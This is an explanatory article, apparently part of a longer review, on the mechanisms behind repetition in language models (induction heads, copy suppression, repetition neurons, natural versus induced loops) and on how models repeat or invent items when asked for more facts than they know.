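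The only real choice is therefore at the first piece. The average probability of the three pieces is 0.71, which makes the name look far more certain than it was when the model started to write it. The example also shows how a model could repeat a drug by accident. Imipramine, an antidepressant, and imiquimod, a skin cream, also begin with "im". If either was due next, copying could still turn it into a second imatinib. (A model that knows the spelling and use of all three drugs would have unequal logits to begin with, and might resist this.)

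Real models can also copy a name as a whole. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy a word piece by piece, from concept induction heads, which give weight to the last piece of an earlier word and copy the whole word. In one of their examples, Llama 2 processes "waxwing", the name of a bird, as "w", "ax" and "wing". Concept heads acting before the word began raised the probability of "ax", its second piece.

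When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads in Llama 2 7B and had it copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped another phrase. Disabling concept heads left verbatim copying intact but made the model worse at translating and naming synonyms. So a model could in principle list paracetamol and later acetaminophen, another name for the same drug, by copying the concept, and a penalty on repeated tokens would not prevent that.

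*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) examines where Qwen3-8B copies names from earlier in a text. The model was given texts such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" with 100 different names, half of them one token long and half two. In one test, the model could draw on the name only within a block of 8 to 12 of its 36 layers. It often produced the right answer when the block was in the second half of the network, but never when it was in the first half. The layers around layer 20 and those near the end mattered most.

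In another test, He and colleagues stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but still let the position that produces the answer attend to it. Almost half the answers then named the right person in a different form, such as "George" for "Orwell". Exact copying seems to depend on the surrounding text as well as the name.

Morand and colleagues tested how much of a name a model stores in the vector at the name's last token. From that vector alone, Microsoft's Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly. When it could also copy from the original text, it reproduced 93%. Without the text, how often a name occurred in the training data mattered more to its accuracy than how many tokens the name had. This suggests that a model relies more on copying for rare drug names than for common ones, although the test did not use medical names.

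### Measuring what one head adds

A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. (To calculate a dot product, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results.) The final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, so the logit is a sum too, and the share of a single head is

$$h \cdot u_{\text{name}}$$

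where $h$ is the head's output and $u_{\text{name}}$ is the unembedding vector of the name. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that the head's output was (2, 1). If drug A's unembedding vector is (1.5, 1), the head adds 3 + 1 = 4 to its logit. If drug B's is (0.5, −1), the head adds 1 − 1 = 0. In practice the result is approximate, because most models rescale the final vector before this step.

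This calculation covers only the head's direct effect, but a head can also change what later heads do, so researchers also intervene on the head itself. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with other names and measured how much the logits changed. A head may still matter more than its removal suggests, because when they disabled the heads that mainly copied names, other heads that had previously done little began copying in their place.

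### Heads that work against copying

In one of Wang and colleagues' test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", since John is the one giving the drink. Both names are in the text, so the model only has to copy the right one and doesn't need to know any facts about either person.

GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average gap was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Wang and colleagues traced this result to 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads, including induction heads, detect that the name has occurred before, which helps prevent the model from repeating it. Other heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads give to "John", so the later heads copy "Mary".

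Two other heads lowered the logit of "Mary", even though it was the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain why in *Copy Suppression* (2023), which examines one of these heads across ordinary web text. In their example "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head then gives a high weight to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a web passage about stopping cocaine and a second substance, the earlier layers predicted "cocaine" again, but the head lowered its logit. The next word in the passage was "alcohol".

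This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on GPT-2 Small's predictions. The head lowers the score of almost any word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared, even when repeating it would be correct. "Mary" meets both conditions, so the head lowers its score too, but not by enough to change the answer. The head also raises the entropy of the predictions, so entropy depends partly on how strongly such heads act, not only on the model's knowledge.

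McDougall and colleagues found weaker cases in Pythia, a family of open models. They do not know why suppressing heads form, but one of their theories is that early layers copy too readily and these heads develop during training to correct for it.

### Models that copy before they suppress

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, October 2026) tracked performance on the same test during training, and its results fit that theory. The study used Pythia because its developers saved 154 versions of each model during training. At first the models did no better than chance at choosing between the two names. They then did worse than chance, giving the repeated name the higher logit in most sentences, and later recovered. Meanwhile, the smallest of the three main models, with 160 million parameters, kept getting better at predicting ordinary text.

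The results were more extreme with names of two tokens. To get the margin, Dahiya and Blondin added the log-probabilities of each name's two tokens and subtracted the wrong name's total from the right name's. At training step 2,000, the average margin for the 160-million-parameter model was −2.255, so the wrong name was typically about nine and a half times as likely. The model gave the right name the higher probability in only 7.5% of the sentences. By the end of training, the average margin was +2.848 and the share was 93.3%.

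To find the cause, they returned to one-token names and intervened in the models at the point where they performed worst. They picked out the heads that seemed to favour the repeated name and replaced each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name recurred. This moved the logits towards the right name in all three models. They also changed what these heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other person's name. The heads' contribution then shifted to the substituted name, which is good evidence that they were copying rather than raising the logit of "John" for some other reason.

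Next they looked at the attention head that did most to make the repeated name less likely in the fully trained model. At the point in training when the 160-million-parameter model did worst, this head put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later it put 85% there, and by the end of training 93%. When they transplanted the fully trained head into the early model and changed nothing else, the early model chose the right name in most sentences.

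| Model size | Right name favoured at worst point | Logit gap at worst point | Change in gap after replacing copying heads | Gap after transplant | Right name favoured after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.7% | −0.753 | +0.804 | +0.849 | 68.7% |
| 410 million | 29.3% | −0.702 | +0.285 | +1.876 | 89.3% |
| 1 billion | 36.3% | −0.543 | +0.381 | +0.984 | 81.0% |

(The gap is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The copying heads' effect comes from a separate set of sentences.)

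The transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the distance to the fully trained model, so other parts must contribute as well. For two-token names, Dahiya and Blondin measured only the probabilities and did not test the causes. They found similar reversals in GPT-2, in another open model called OLMo and in larger versions of Pythia, but do not claim that the same circuit causes them. They also do not explain why copying develops first.

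The early models didn't usually write the wrong name either. In 98.67% of the sentences, greedy decoding with the 160-million-parameter model would have picked neither name. The experiment still helps interpret repetition, because the right name was in the text. The models favoured the repeated name because copying was already strong while suppression was still weak, not because they lacked a fact.

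### Repetition neurons

Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each token's vector separately. Each neuron in these layers produces a single number called its activation. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, collecting 1,000 texts from each in which the model had begun to repeat itself. They compared every neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activation kept rising as the repetition went on. Most were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle of the network.

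Switching these neurons off at the point where a text began to repeat reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in normal texts caused repetition. In a passage about kitchen sinks, for example, the model finished its sentence and then began to copy earlier ones. But switching on random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, so general disruption can also produce it.

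Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of repetition to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained. Some of the rest may have a different source, since Mahaut and Franzon compared attention heads in two kinds of loop and concluded that a different mechanism sustains each kind.

### When more copies have less effect

Repeating a word more times can make a model less likely to copy it into a new sentence. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Immediately after the repeated words, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20, much like the self-reinforcement in earlier experiments. In a new sentence that followed the repeated words, the probability rose at first and then fell, averaging 0.223 after 3 copies and 0.065 after 30 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

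All 13 models showed some decline in the new sentence, though it was small in the weakest case. Thirty copies of an unrelated word left the noun with a probability below 0.001, unlike thirty copies of the noun itself. Attention gave each copy less weight as the number of copies grew, but Wang does not establish that this caused the decline.

A row of identical nouns is very unlike normal text, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a drug mentioned thirty times in one paragraph is more likely to appear in the next one than a drug mentioned three times. Self-reinforcement may be strong within a loop and much weaker once the model starts a different sentence.

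### The same circuit does useful work

Besides keeping names consistent, induction heads seem to help with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that this ability improves sharply early in training, at the same time as induction heads form. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the ability. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

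Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They gave it ten labelled examples and asked it to label one more. In one task, the correct label was "Foo" for a repeating sequence such as "X K X K" and "Bar" for a non-repeating one such as "J Z X W". Disabling the 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour reduced repetition in the model's writing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on patterned sequences by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task.

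Disabling 250 repetition neurons in the last layers lowered scores by a similar amount. Disabling 250 in the middle layers lowered scores by at most 7 points and still reduced repetition. Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. Hiraoka and Inui had found that the layers with induction heads only partly match the layers with repetition neurons, so this order remains a hypothesis.

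An active copying circuit is therefore normal, and its effect on the text depends on what else contributes to the logits. The 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes induction heads as toxic only when their contribution to the logits overwhelms that of the other heads.

Suppose a model is listing treatments for a disease and has already named drug A, and an induction head raises drug A's logit from 1 to 5. If the model's weights store drug B as another treatment, drug B might have a logit of 7, and the model names drug B next with a probability of 0.88. If the weights store no other treatment, drug B might have a logit of 1, and the model repeats drug A with a probability of 0.98. The induction head adds 4 to drug A's logit in both cases, so its activity alone doesn't show whether the weights store another treatment.

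## The same loop produced in two ways

Once a passage has appeared in the text, induction heads can keep the model repeating it. Mahaut and Franzon tested whether every loop depends on these heads by getting the same model to write the same loop from two different prompts and comparing what happened inside the network. The repeated words were identical, so any internal difference had to come from the text before them.

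### One loop, two prompts

Mahaut and Franzon used three models from the Pythia family and did most of their analysis on the middle one, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Their prompts were the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. The model continued each prompt with greedy decoding. When the output fell into a loop, they extended the prompt to the point where the loop began. They call these repetitions natural.

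For the other kind of prompt, they discarded everything before the loop and showed the model only the looping sequence, twice in a row, so that the obvious continuation was a third copy. These repetitions are induced.

One natural prompt was a heading from a film download site, "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download". With greedy decoding, the model continued with "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download" and then kept repeating that line. A prompt containing only the Mortal Kombat line produced the same loop. The first prompt didn't mention Mortal Kombat, so the title must have come from the model's weights, and the model could only have started copying it afterwards.

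| Model | Openings tested | Openings that led to a loop | Induced prompts that led to a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,000 | 98.9% | 100% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 16,000 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,000 | 83.1% | 100% |

The repeated sequences were about 25 tokens long on average, except in the smallest model, which mostly produced very short ones.

Mahaut and Franzon take the natural rates to confirm that smaller models repeat more. The smallest model clearly does, but the largest looped just as often as the middle one, despite having nearly five times as many parameters. With 1,000 openings, chance alone could move the largest model's rate by about two percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a small improvement but not a large one. The sharp fall that Li and colleagues saw in OPT models was in duplicate word pairs, which can become less common even if just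 as many outputs end in a loop. Mahaut and Franzon also say that more extensively trained models repeat less, but these rates aren't evidence either way, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text.

### Which attention heads took part

In induced loops, a few attention heads accounted for most of the repetition. Other heads counteracted it, and their effect grew as the loop continued. These may resemble the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small, but Mahaut and Franzon do not settle what role they play. In natural loops, many heads across the network were active from an early stage.

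This contrast rests mainly on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The smallest model relied on the same two heads in both conditions, so it may have only one way of looping. The largest showed hints of the contrast, but Mahaut and Franzon followed it for only six cycles. They also ran it at reduced numerical precision to save memory, and they warn that its results should therefore be interpreted with more caution.

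A head can also be active without the loop depending on it. Disabling the few heads that dominate induced loops would be a stronger test. If natural loops continued at the same rate, they would need another explanation. Another test would use a model that had learned to copy less readily. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes a training method called HAPAX, which does not reward the model for predicting tokens that an induction head could have predicted. Verbatim copying fell by 66%, yet the models beat ordinary ones on 13 of 21 tasks that required learning from examples in the prompt. If such a model fell into natural loops as often as an ordinary one, that would be good evidence for two mechanisms.

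The two kinds of repetition also develop at different times. According to Mahaut and Franzon, the heads behind induced loops specialise gradually during training, whereas natural repetition appears early. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* offers some independent support, having found a strong bias towards repetition early in the training of small transformers and of Pythia and OLMo. At that stage, the vectors at different tokens pointed in almost the same direction.

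Parallel vectors can cause repetition without any copying. Suppose the final vector is $h$ at one position and $c\,h$ at the next, where $c$ is a positive number. The logit of a token with unembedding vector $u$ is then

$$(c\,h)\cdot u = c\,(h\cdot u).$$

Every logit at the second position is $c$ times its value at the first, so their order stays the same and greedy decoding picks the same token twice. This would produce one token over and over. It can't by itself explain a 25-token cycle in a fully trained model, but it shows that a network can repeat itself without a dedicated repetition circuit.

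The heads also attended to different tokens in the two kinds of loop. In natural loops, they gave a disproportionate share of their attention to tokens that carry little information. (*Resource Consumption Threats* gives newlines as an example.) Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve relevant context. That is possible, but a head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the context is useful to it. Attention to a newline may only mean that the head is contributing little. Failing to retrieve something from the context is also different from lacking parametric knowledge, which the experiment didn't measure. Continuing a page of download links doesn't require any particular fact that Pythia might have lacked.

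Hiraoka and Inui favour a single explanation. They studied loops that arose by themselves and concluded from the rising activity of repetition neurons that looping is a copying task, similar to in-context learning. The two views can be reconciled if different sets of heads feed the same neurons in later layers. Mahaut and Franzon think the mechanisms may become more alike as a loop goes on and the repeated text fills more of the context. But looping and in-context learning can't be exactly the same, since Doan and colleagues reduced looping with little damage to in-context learning.

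### What sampling changed

Mahaut and Franzon then replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. When p was below 0.5, nearly all the outputs still looped. This is not very surprising, because top-p sampling behaves much like greedy decoding at such low values.

Mahaut and Franzon compared each loop produced by sampling with the one from greedy decoding. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts consists of the same words in the same order, from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. When the prompt contained only one copy of the sequence, the scores were below 0.5 for induced loops and below 0.25 for natural ones, so sampling had often produced a different loop.

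With more copies in the prompt, the two conditions moved apart. Induced loops kept to the original words even at high values of p. Natural prompts also went on producing loops, but the repeated words varied. The film example shows the difference:

| Setting | After the Mortal Kombat prompt | After the Justice League prompt |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | The Mortal Kombat line, repeated | A line offering the Justice League film |
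| p = 0.6 | The same | A sentence about a DC Comics film with a female lead |
| p = 1 | The same | Text about "Sonic Boom", with no loop |

The paper's discussion section says that sampling tends to change the repeated words in induced loops too. This fits the paper's results for a single copy but not for several copies.

These rates are consistent with the finding that nucleus sampling almost eliminated loops in GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues started from ordinary web text and used p = 0.95, whereas many of these prompts already contained several copies of a loop. The new result is that a model can change its words and still be looping. If a list stops repeating drug A under sampling and starts repeating drug B, a test that only checks for drug A would wrongly indicate that the looping had stopped.

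### Confidence at the first copy and at the tenth

In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycles, and the entropy was low. In induced loops, the probability started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. The rise was steeper in larger models, and their entropy fell faster. After more cycles, the model was highly confident in both kinds of loop.

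Mahaut and Franzon conclude that a natural loop draws on broad information from the context, while an induced loop develops only once there is enough repeated text to copy. At least part of this difference comes from how they built the prompts. They generated the natural loops by greedy decoding, so every token in the first copy was the model's top choice given the preceding context. The induced prompt contains the same tokens without that context. Its first copy presumably comes at the start of the text, where the model has almost nothing to base a prediction on. Almost any sentence would become less probable if removed from its context.

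They also kept only the openings that led to loops. Xu and colleagues had found that repetition raises a sentence's probability most when the sentence was probable to begin with, so this selection favours such sentences.

The openings that didn't loop, about 2,800 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, could serve as a control. One could insert a looping sequence after each opening and measure the probability of each successive copy. The induced loops would then follow ordinary text, as the natural loops do. If many heads then became active early on, the diffuse activity in natural loops would result from the ordinary text in the context and wouldn't point to a separate way of looping.

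Even in a natural loop, confidence can be uneven early on. With the Justice League prompt, greedy decoding produced a line beginning with "Mortal", but sampling at p = 0.2 produced one beginning with "The". The sampler can depart from the top token only if that token's probability is below 0.2, so the model had low confidence in how to start the loop. Its confidence was probably high once a title was under way, as with the later pieces of "imatinib", so an average over the whole cycle would hide the low confidence at the start.

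Despite these problems, the comparison helps distinguish early confidence from late confidence. In a constructed example with only two candidate tokens, the token that will be repeated leads its rival by 3 logits in its natural context and trails by 1 without that context. Copying adds nothing at the first copy, 2 logits at the second and 8 by the tenth.

| Copy | Added by copying | Probability in the natural loop | Probability in the induced loop |
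|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Second | 2 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Tenth | 8 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

The two cases are easy to tell apart at the first repeat, but by the tenth copy, copying has raised the probability of the repeated words so much that it no longer shows where the loop came from. If the probability starts out modest and then climbs steeply, that suggests copying is taking over. If it was high before any copying, something else already favoured those words, such as a stored fact or a familiar format like a download page.

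In a list of drugs, the probability to check is therefore that of a name's first token when the name is first repeated. Even a high probability doesn't show that the model has knowledge of the drug, because a single earlier mention may already have raised it.

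## Lists that ask for more facts than the model has

Unlike the experiments described so far, *From Loops to Oops*, by Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, controlled what the model knew about its subject by asking for more facts than exist. The prompt asked for 25 colours of the Olympic rings, which have only five. After the fifth colour, a model that keeps writing must either invent something or repeat itself.

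"From Loops to Oops" calls both repetition and hallucination fallbacks, meaning things a model does when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. On this view, the model's size and training determine which one appears. This is the main argument for treating repetition as a response to missing knowledge.

### Four sets of prompts

| Dataset | Contents | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 questions about common knowledge | "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" |
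| Qampari | 100 questions with answers from Wikipedia | "The following 25 manga were drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami" |
| FakeQampari | The Qampari questions with invented subjects | "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura" |
| BioGeneration | 125 people at five levels of fame | "The following is a bio of Harrison Ford" |

Most of the results come from TriviaFacts. Ivgi and colleagues started with nearly 300 questions and kept those with short, undisputed answers, at least some of which any graduate student could name. No question has more than 15 right answers (an appendix puts the limit at 10), so at least ten of the 25 places can't be filled correctly. For FakeQampari, ChatGPT made up the names, and the researchers checked that no real person had them. Haru Tanemura, for example, is not a known manga artist, so the question about that name has no right answers.

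The experiments covered all eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For Pythia and OLMo, they also included versions saved during training. The chat models included Dolly, a version of Pythia fine-tuned to follow instructions. All models used greedy decoding unless stated otherwise.

A program compared each list entry with the right answers. It labelled the first appearance of an answer as correct or hallucinated, and every later appearance as repeated. For the biographies, ChatGPT split the text into single statements and checked them against Wikipedia.

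### Small models repeat and large ones invent

The smallest Pythia models recalled few facts on TriviaFacts and filled much of the list by repeating them. Larger models gave more correct answers, repeated less and made up more answers. The same trend appeared in OLMo and Llama 2, and on the Qampari questions.

Longer training had a similar effect. After only 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia 6.9B mostly repeated itself, while later versions of the same model gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction tuning also reduced repetition and increased invented answers, especially in the OLMo and Llama models.

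Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its chat version often stopped early or changed the subject, so it produced fewer answers of every kind, but the share of its answers that were made up rose slightly.

On FakeQampari, where no answer could be correct, about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters were hallucinations, compared with over 30% from larger models. The Pythia models never declined to answer, so most of the larger models' other answers were presumably repeats, and repetition was probably still more common than hallucination even in those models.

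The trend also held when the researchers made the prompt less demanding by removing the number 25, so that it read "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". As Pythia models got larger, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

When a list has a fixed length, avoiding repeats inevitably produces some hallucinations. A model asked for 25 Olympic colours has 20 places left after naming all five, and unless it stops, it must fill each one with a repeat or a hallucination. The decline in repeats is therefore not independent evidence that repetition and hallucination have the same cause. In the lists without a requested length, hallucinations accounted for about half of the fall in repeats (3.3 of 6.7).

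Another weakness of the Qampari results is that the dataset's answer lists are incomplete. Ikegami also drew a Spider-Man manga that is missing from the list, so naming it would count as a hallucination. Larger models probably know more of these missing answers, which would exaggerate the rise in hallucinations. TriviaFacts largely avoids this problem because its answer lists are meant to be complete.

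The biography task is closer to ordinary use because it doesn't require a fixed number of facts. At a temperature of 0.5, larger Pythia models stated more facts about very obscure people and hallucinated more.

Mahaut and Franzon suggest that larger models repeat less because they have more evidence to draw on for each token. But in their own test on web text, size made no difference between the two larger Pythia models, so size may matter more when the prompt asks for facts.

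### The order within one list

Ivgi and colleagues found that most lists begin with correct answers, continue with hallucinations and end with repeats. One list of "25 planets" began with the eight planets in order, followed by Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. These five orbit the Sun but count as hallucinations here because they are not planets. The remaining twelve entries repeated Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno.

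Lists usually follow this order, but not always. One list of halogens, a group of chemical elements, began with two wrong answers, caesium and neon. Fluorine, bromine and iodine came after them, and chlorine was eighth.

To test the order statistically, they gave each repeat a value of 1, each hallucination 2 and each correct answer 3, and defined the ShiftScore of a list of $n$ answers as

$$\text{ShiftScore} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}[f_{i+1} \ge f_i].$$

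Here $f_i$ is the value of answer $i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of steps at which the value stays the same or rises. But in the reported order, the values fall from 3 to 2 to 1. The inequality seems to be reversed, and $\le$ would match the paper's description.

Reversing the sign doesn't fully solve the problem. In the planets list, the value stays the same at 22 of the 24 steps from one answer to the next, and falls at the other two.

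| Order of the 25 labels | Score with ≥, as printed | Score with ≤ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, invented, repeated (the actual list) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Repeated, invented, correct (the reverse) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Random order, on average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With either sign, both the reported order and its exact reverse score well above a random order. The score mainly measures whether answers with the same label come in unbroken runs. The researchers compared real lists with random orderings for 14 models, and every p-value was below $10^{-8}$. This is strong evidence that the labels are not randomly ordered, but not that they follow the reported order. The researchers' plots, which show the label of every answer in each list, are better evidence for the direction.

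Part of that direction follows from the labelling rule. The first mention of an answer can never count as a repeat, so repeats tend to come late whatever the model does. If a program picked each of 25 answers at random from the 13 names in the planets list, the chance of a repeat would rise from zero on the first answer to 85% on the last, even though the program picks every answer the same way.

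But the rule can't explain the whole pattern. This program would have about a 1 in 49,000 chance of naming all 13 before repeating any, and the real model did that. The rule also doesn't explain why correct answers usually come before invented ones.

### Gradual decline in longer texts

In prose, the change is more gradual. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with some of her real films, then invented names for her parents. It then restated earlier facts in new words and finally repeated them verbatim. The program labelled some of the reworded facts as correct again instead of as repeats, so the labels undercount repetition in prose.

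Ivgi and colleagues therefore also used a DiversityScore, which is the number of different tokens in a text divided by its length:

$$\text{DiversityScore} = \frac{\text{number of different tokens}}{\text{total number of tokens}}.$$

Three copies of a phrase made of four different tokens would score 4/12, or 0.33. Human text from Wikipedia, up to 512 tokens long, typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and Llama 3 8B showed a similar decline. Scores tend to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur, so only texts of similar length are comparable.

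It isn't clear how much ignorance contributes to this decline. The paper's main text describes these as biographies of well-known people, chosen because the models should be least uncertain about them, but the caption of the corresponding plot describes the people as rare. If the main text is right, the models became repetitive on the subjects they had the most facts about.

### Why inventions come before repeats

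A model has to avoid repeating items in any list, even when it has every fact the list asks for. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examines how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B avoid repetition when they name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

At each new entry, the attention layers first carry the subject, such as the country's name, to the position where the model is writing. The feed-forward layers then raise the logits of all three answers, including any that the model has already given. In the last few layers, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits again, and the feed-forward layers lower them further.

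This mechanism could explain both the order within a list and the difference between small and large models. In a constructed example, a question has five correct answers and 20 plausible wrong ones. Each answer is one token, and suppression lowers the logit of a used answer by 4. The large model has stored stronger associations between the subject and the wrong answers than the small model has.

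| Candidate | Logit in a small model | Logit in a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, not yet used | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong, not yet used | 0 | 3 |
| Correct, already used | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, already used | −4 | −1 |

With greedy decoding, both models first list the five correct answers. The small model then repeats one of them, because a used correct answer has a logit of 2 and an unused wrong answer has a logit of 0. The large model lists all 20 wrong answers before it repeats anything.

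Both models have stored every correct answer in this example, but the small model lacks plausible wrong ones. Repetition could therefore show that a model has few relevant associations stored, even when it has stored every correct answer to the question.

The example leaves out copying and doesn't explain which answers a model returns to. In the real planets list, the model went back to the asteroids, not to Mercury. Yan and Jia analysed only lists with three correct answers and didn't examine what happens when a model has no correct answers left.

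### What happens at higher temperatures

Greedy decoding may have caused some of the repeats, so Ivgi and colleagues also sampled five answers per question from Pythia 12B at a range of temperatures. At higher temperatures, the model repeated itself less, hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. The shift from repeats to hallucinations also occurred in other Pythia models and with top-p sampling at higher values of p.

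In the constructed example, once the small model has named the five correct answers, each of them has a logit of 2 and each of the 20 unused wrong answers has a logit of 0. Greedy decoding then always repeats a correct answer. Sampling picks a wrong answer 35% of the time at temperature 1 and about 60% of the time at temperature 2.

Sampling produced fewer correct answers than greedy decoding, which supports the view that the models had run out of facts. If greedy decoding had been keeping known facts out of the lists, sampling should have produced more. However, random choice also loses some correct answers, as in the Canberra example, and these losses could outweigh a small gain from facts that greedy decoding had missed.

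Sampling removed nearly all of GPT-2's loops, but on these list questions it often replaced a visible error with one that is harder to notice.

### Running out of answers and not knowing them

Repetition in this design does not necessarily show that a model lacks knowledge. More learning can remove epistemic uncertainty, but the Olympic rings have only five colours to learn. Even a perfectly informed model would have to repeat itself or invent colours if it had to write 25. Unlike an ignorant model, it could recognise that the list was complete and stop if allowed to.

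According to Ivgi and colleagues, base models (those without instruction tuning) are generally unable to produce texts shorter than those they were trained on, so they write until they reach the length limit, even when the prompt doesn't specify how many answers to give. One model, asked for 25 phases of human sleep, gave five answers (REM sleep, NREM sleep, wakefulness, light sleep and deep sleep) and cycled through them four more times. This shows that the model couldn't stop, but it is little evidence of whether the model was missing any facts about sleep.

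To let base models end a list instead of inventing answers, the researchers first showed them three finished lists, such as the two moons of Mars, each followed by a change of topic. Pythia and OLMo changed topic only slightly more often and still invented more than seven answers per list on average. Llama 2 and Llama 3 changed topic much more often. Pythia 410M appeared to do so too, but it usually wrote about five facts, often with repeats, and then repeated the same list indefinitely.

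Nearly all the chat models tested hallucinated more when they were told to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more.

FakeQampari is better evidence, since no model can have stored the works of an artist who doesn't exist. Models of all sizes repeated themselves on these questions, so repetition does occur when a model lacks the knowledge. But we can't tell from repetition alone whether a model knows nothing about the subject or has already given every correct answer.

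A poor list doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge either. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on sets defined by a rule. The models could state the rule almost perfectly and judge well whether a given item belonged, but they left out valid items when asked to list them all. A model 24 times the size of another still had this gap.

The experiment also does not directly measure uncertainty. Ivgi and colleagues infer it from the questions, assuming that nothing else would make a model answer an easy factual question wrongly. They note that the final logits may not reveal uncertainty, because a fallback that has already begun can raise the logits of particular tokens. This makes their account harder to test, because high confidence would not count against it even though low confidence would support it.

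The code for *From Loops to Oops* saves the five most probable tokens at every step, so one could check the probability of the first token of the first repeated answer. A low probability would suggest that the model had no strong candidate. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* argues that a model puts more probability on an easy repeated step when the correct one is hard to learn, which is a theoretical reason to expect more repetition when a model lacks knowledge.

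### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), which asked models to extract more items from documents than the documents contained. The facts were in the context, so the test doesn't measure knowledge stored in the models' weights, but it does show how newer models respond when asked for an impossible number of items.

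Researchers gave eight open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, 558 emails, receipts, job advertisements and other documents, and asked them to list items from the text. Some prompts included a template that set a minimum of three or five entries. The share of lists with more distinct entries than the document had items was 34.5% without a minimum and 55.4% with one. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B had to list at least three purchases from a receipt that showed only one, it added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" to the list.

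Repeats rose only slightly, from 12.5% of entries without a minimum to 13.9% with one. About 63% of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind, like the totals on the receipt, and most of the rest were inventions. This fits the finding that stronger models invent more than they repeat, but the two tests differ in important ways. In this test, the models were never more than five entries short, compared with 20 for the Olympic rings, and they had a whole document to take other text from.

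When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it exceeded the true number of items in 81% to 83% of lists with a minimum, up from 43% to 47% without reasoning. In nearly nine out of ten of the lists that were too long, the reasoning included a statement that there weren't enough items, so the surplus entries were not simply due to a failure to detect the shortage. The model apparently treated the minimum as an instruction to follow.

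When the prompt also told the model to list all available items if there were fewer than requested, the share of lists that were too long fell to 31.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. This worked much better than the earlier experiment's instruction to list only facts the model was sure of. It may be easier for a model to check whether an item is in a document than whether it has stored a fact.

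A study of computer programming offers a rough parallel to the invented manga artist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that nobody could fulfil, some of which involved things that don't exist. When models hallucinated, 66% of the time they did so confidently, without warning that something was wrong.

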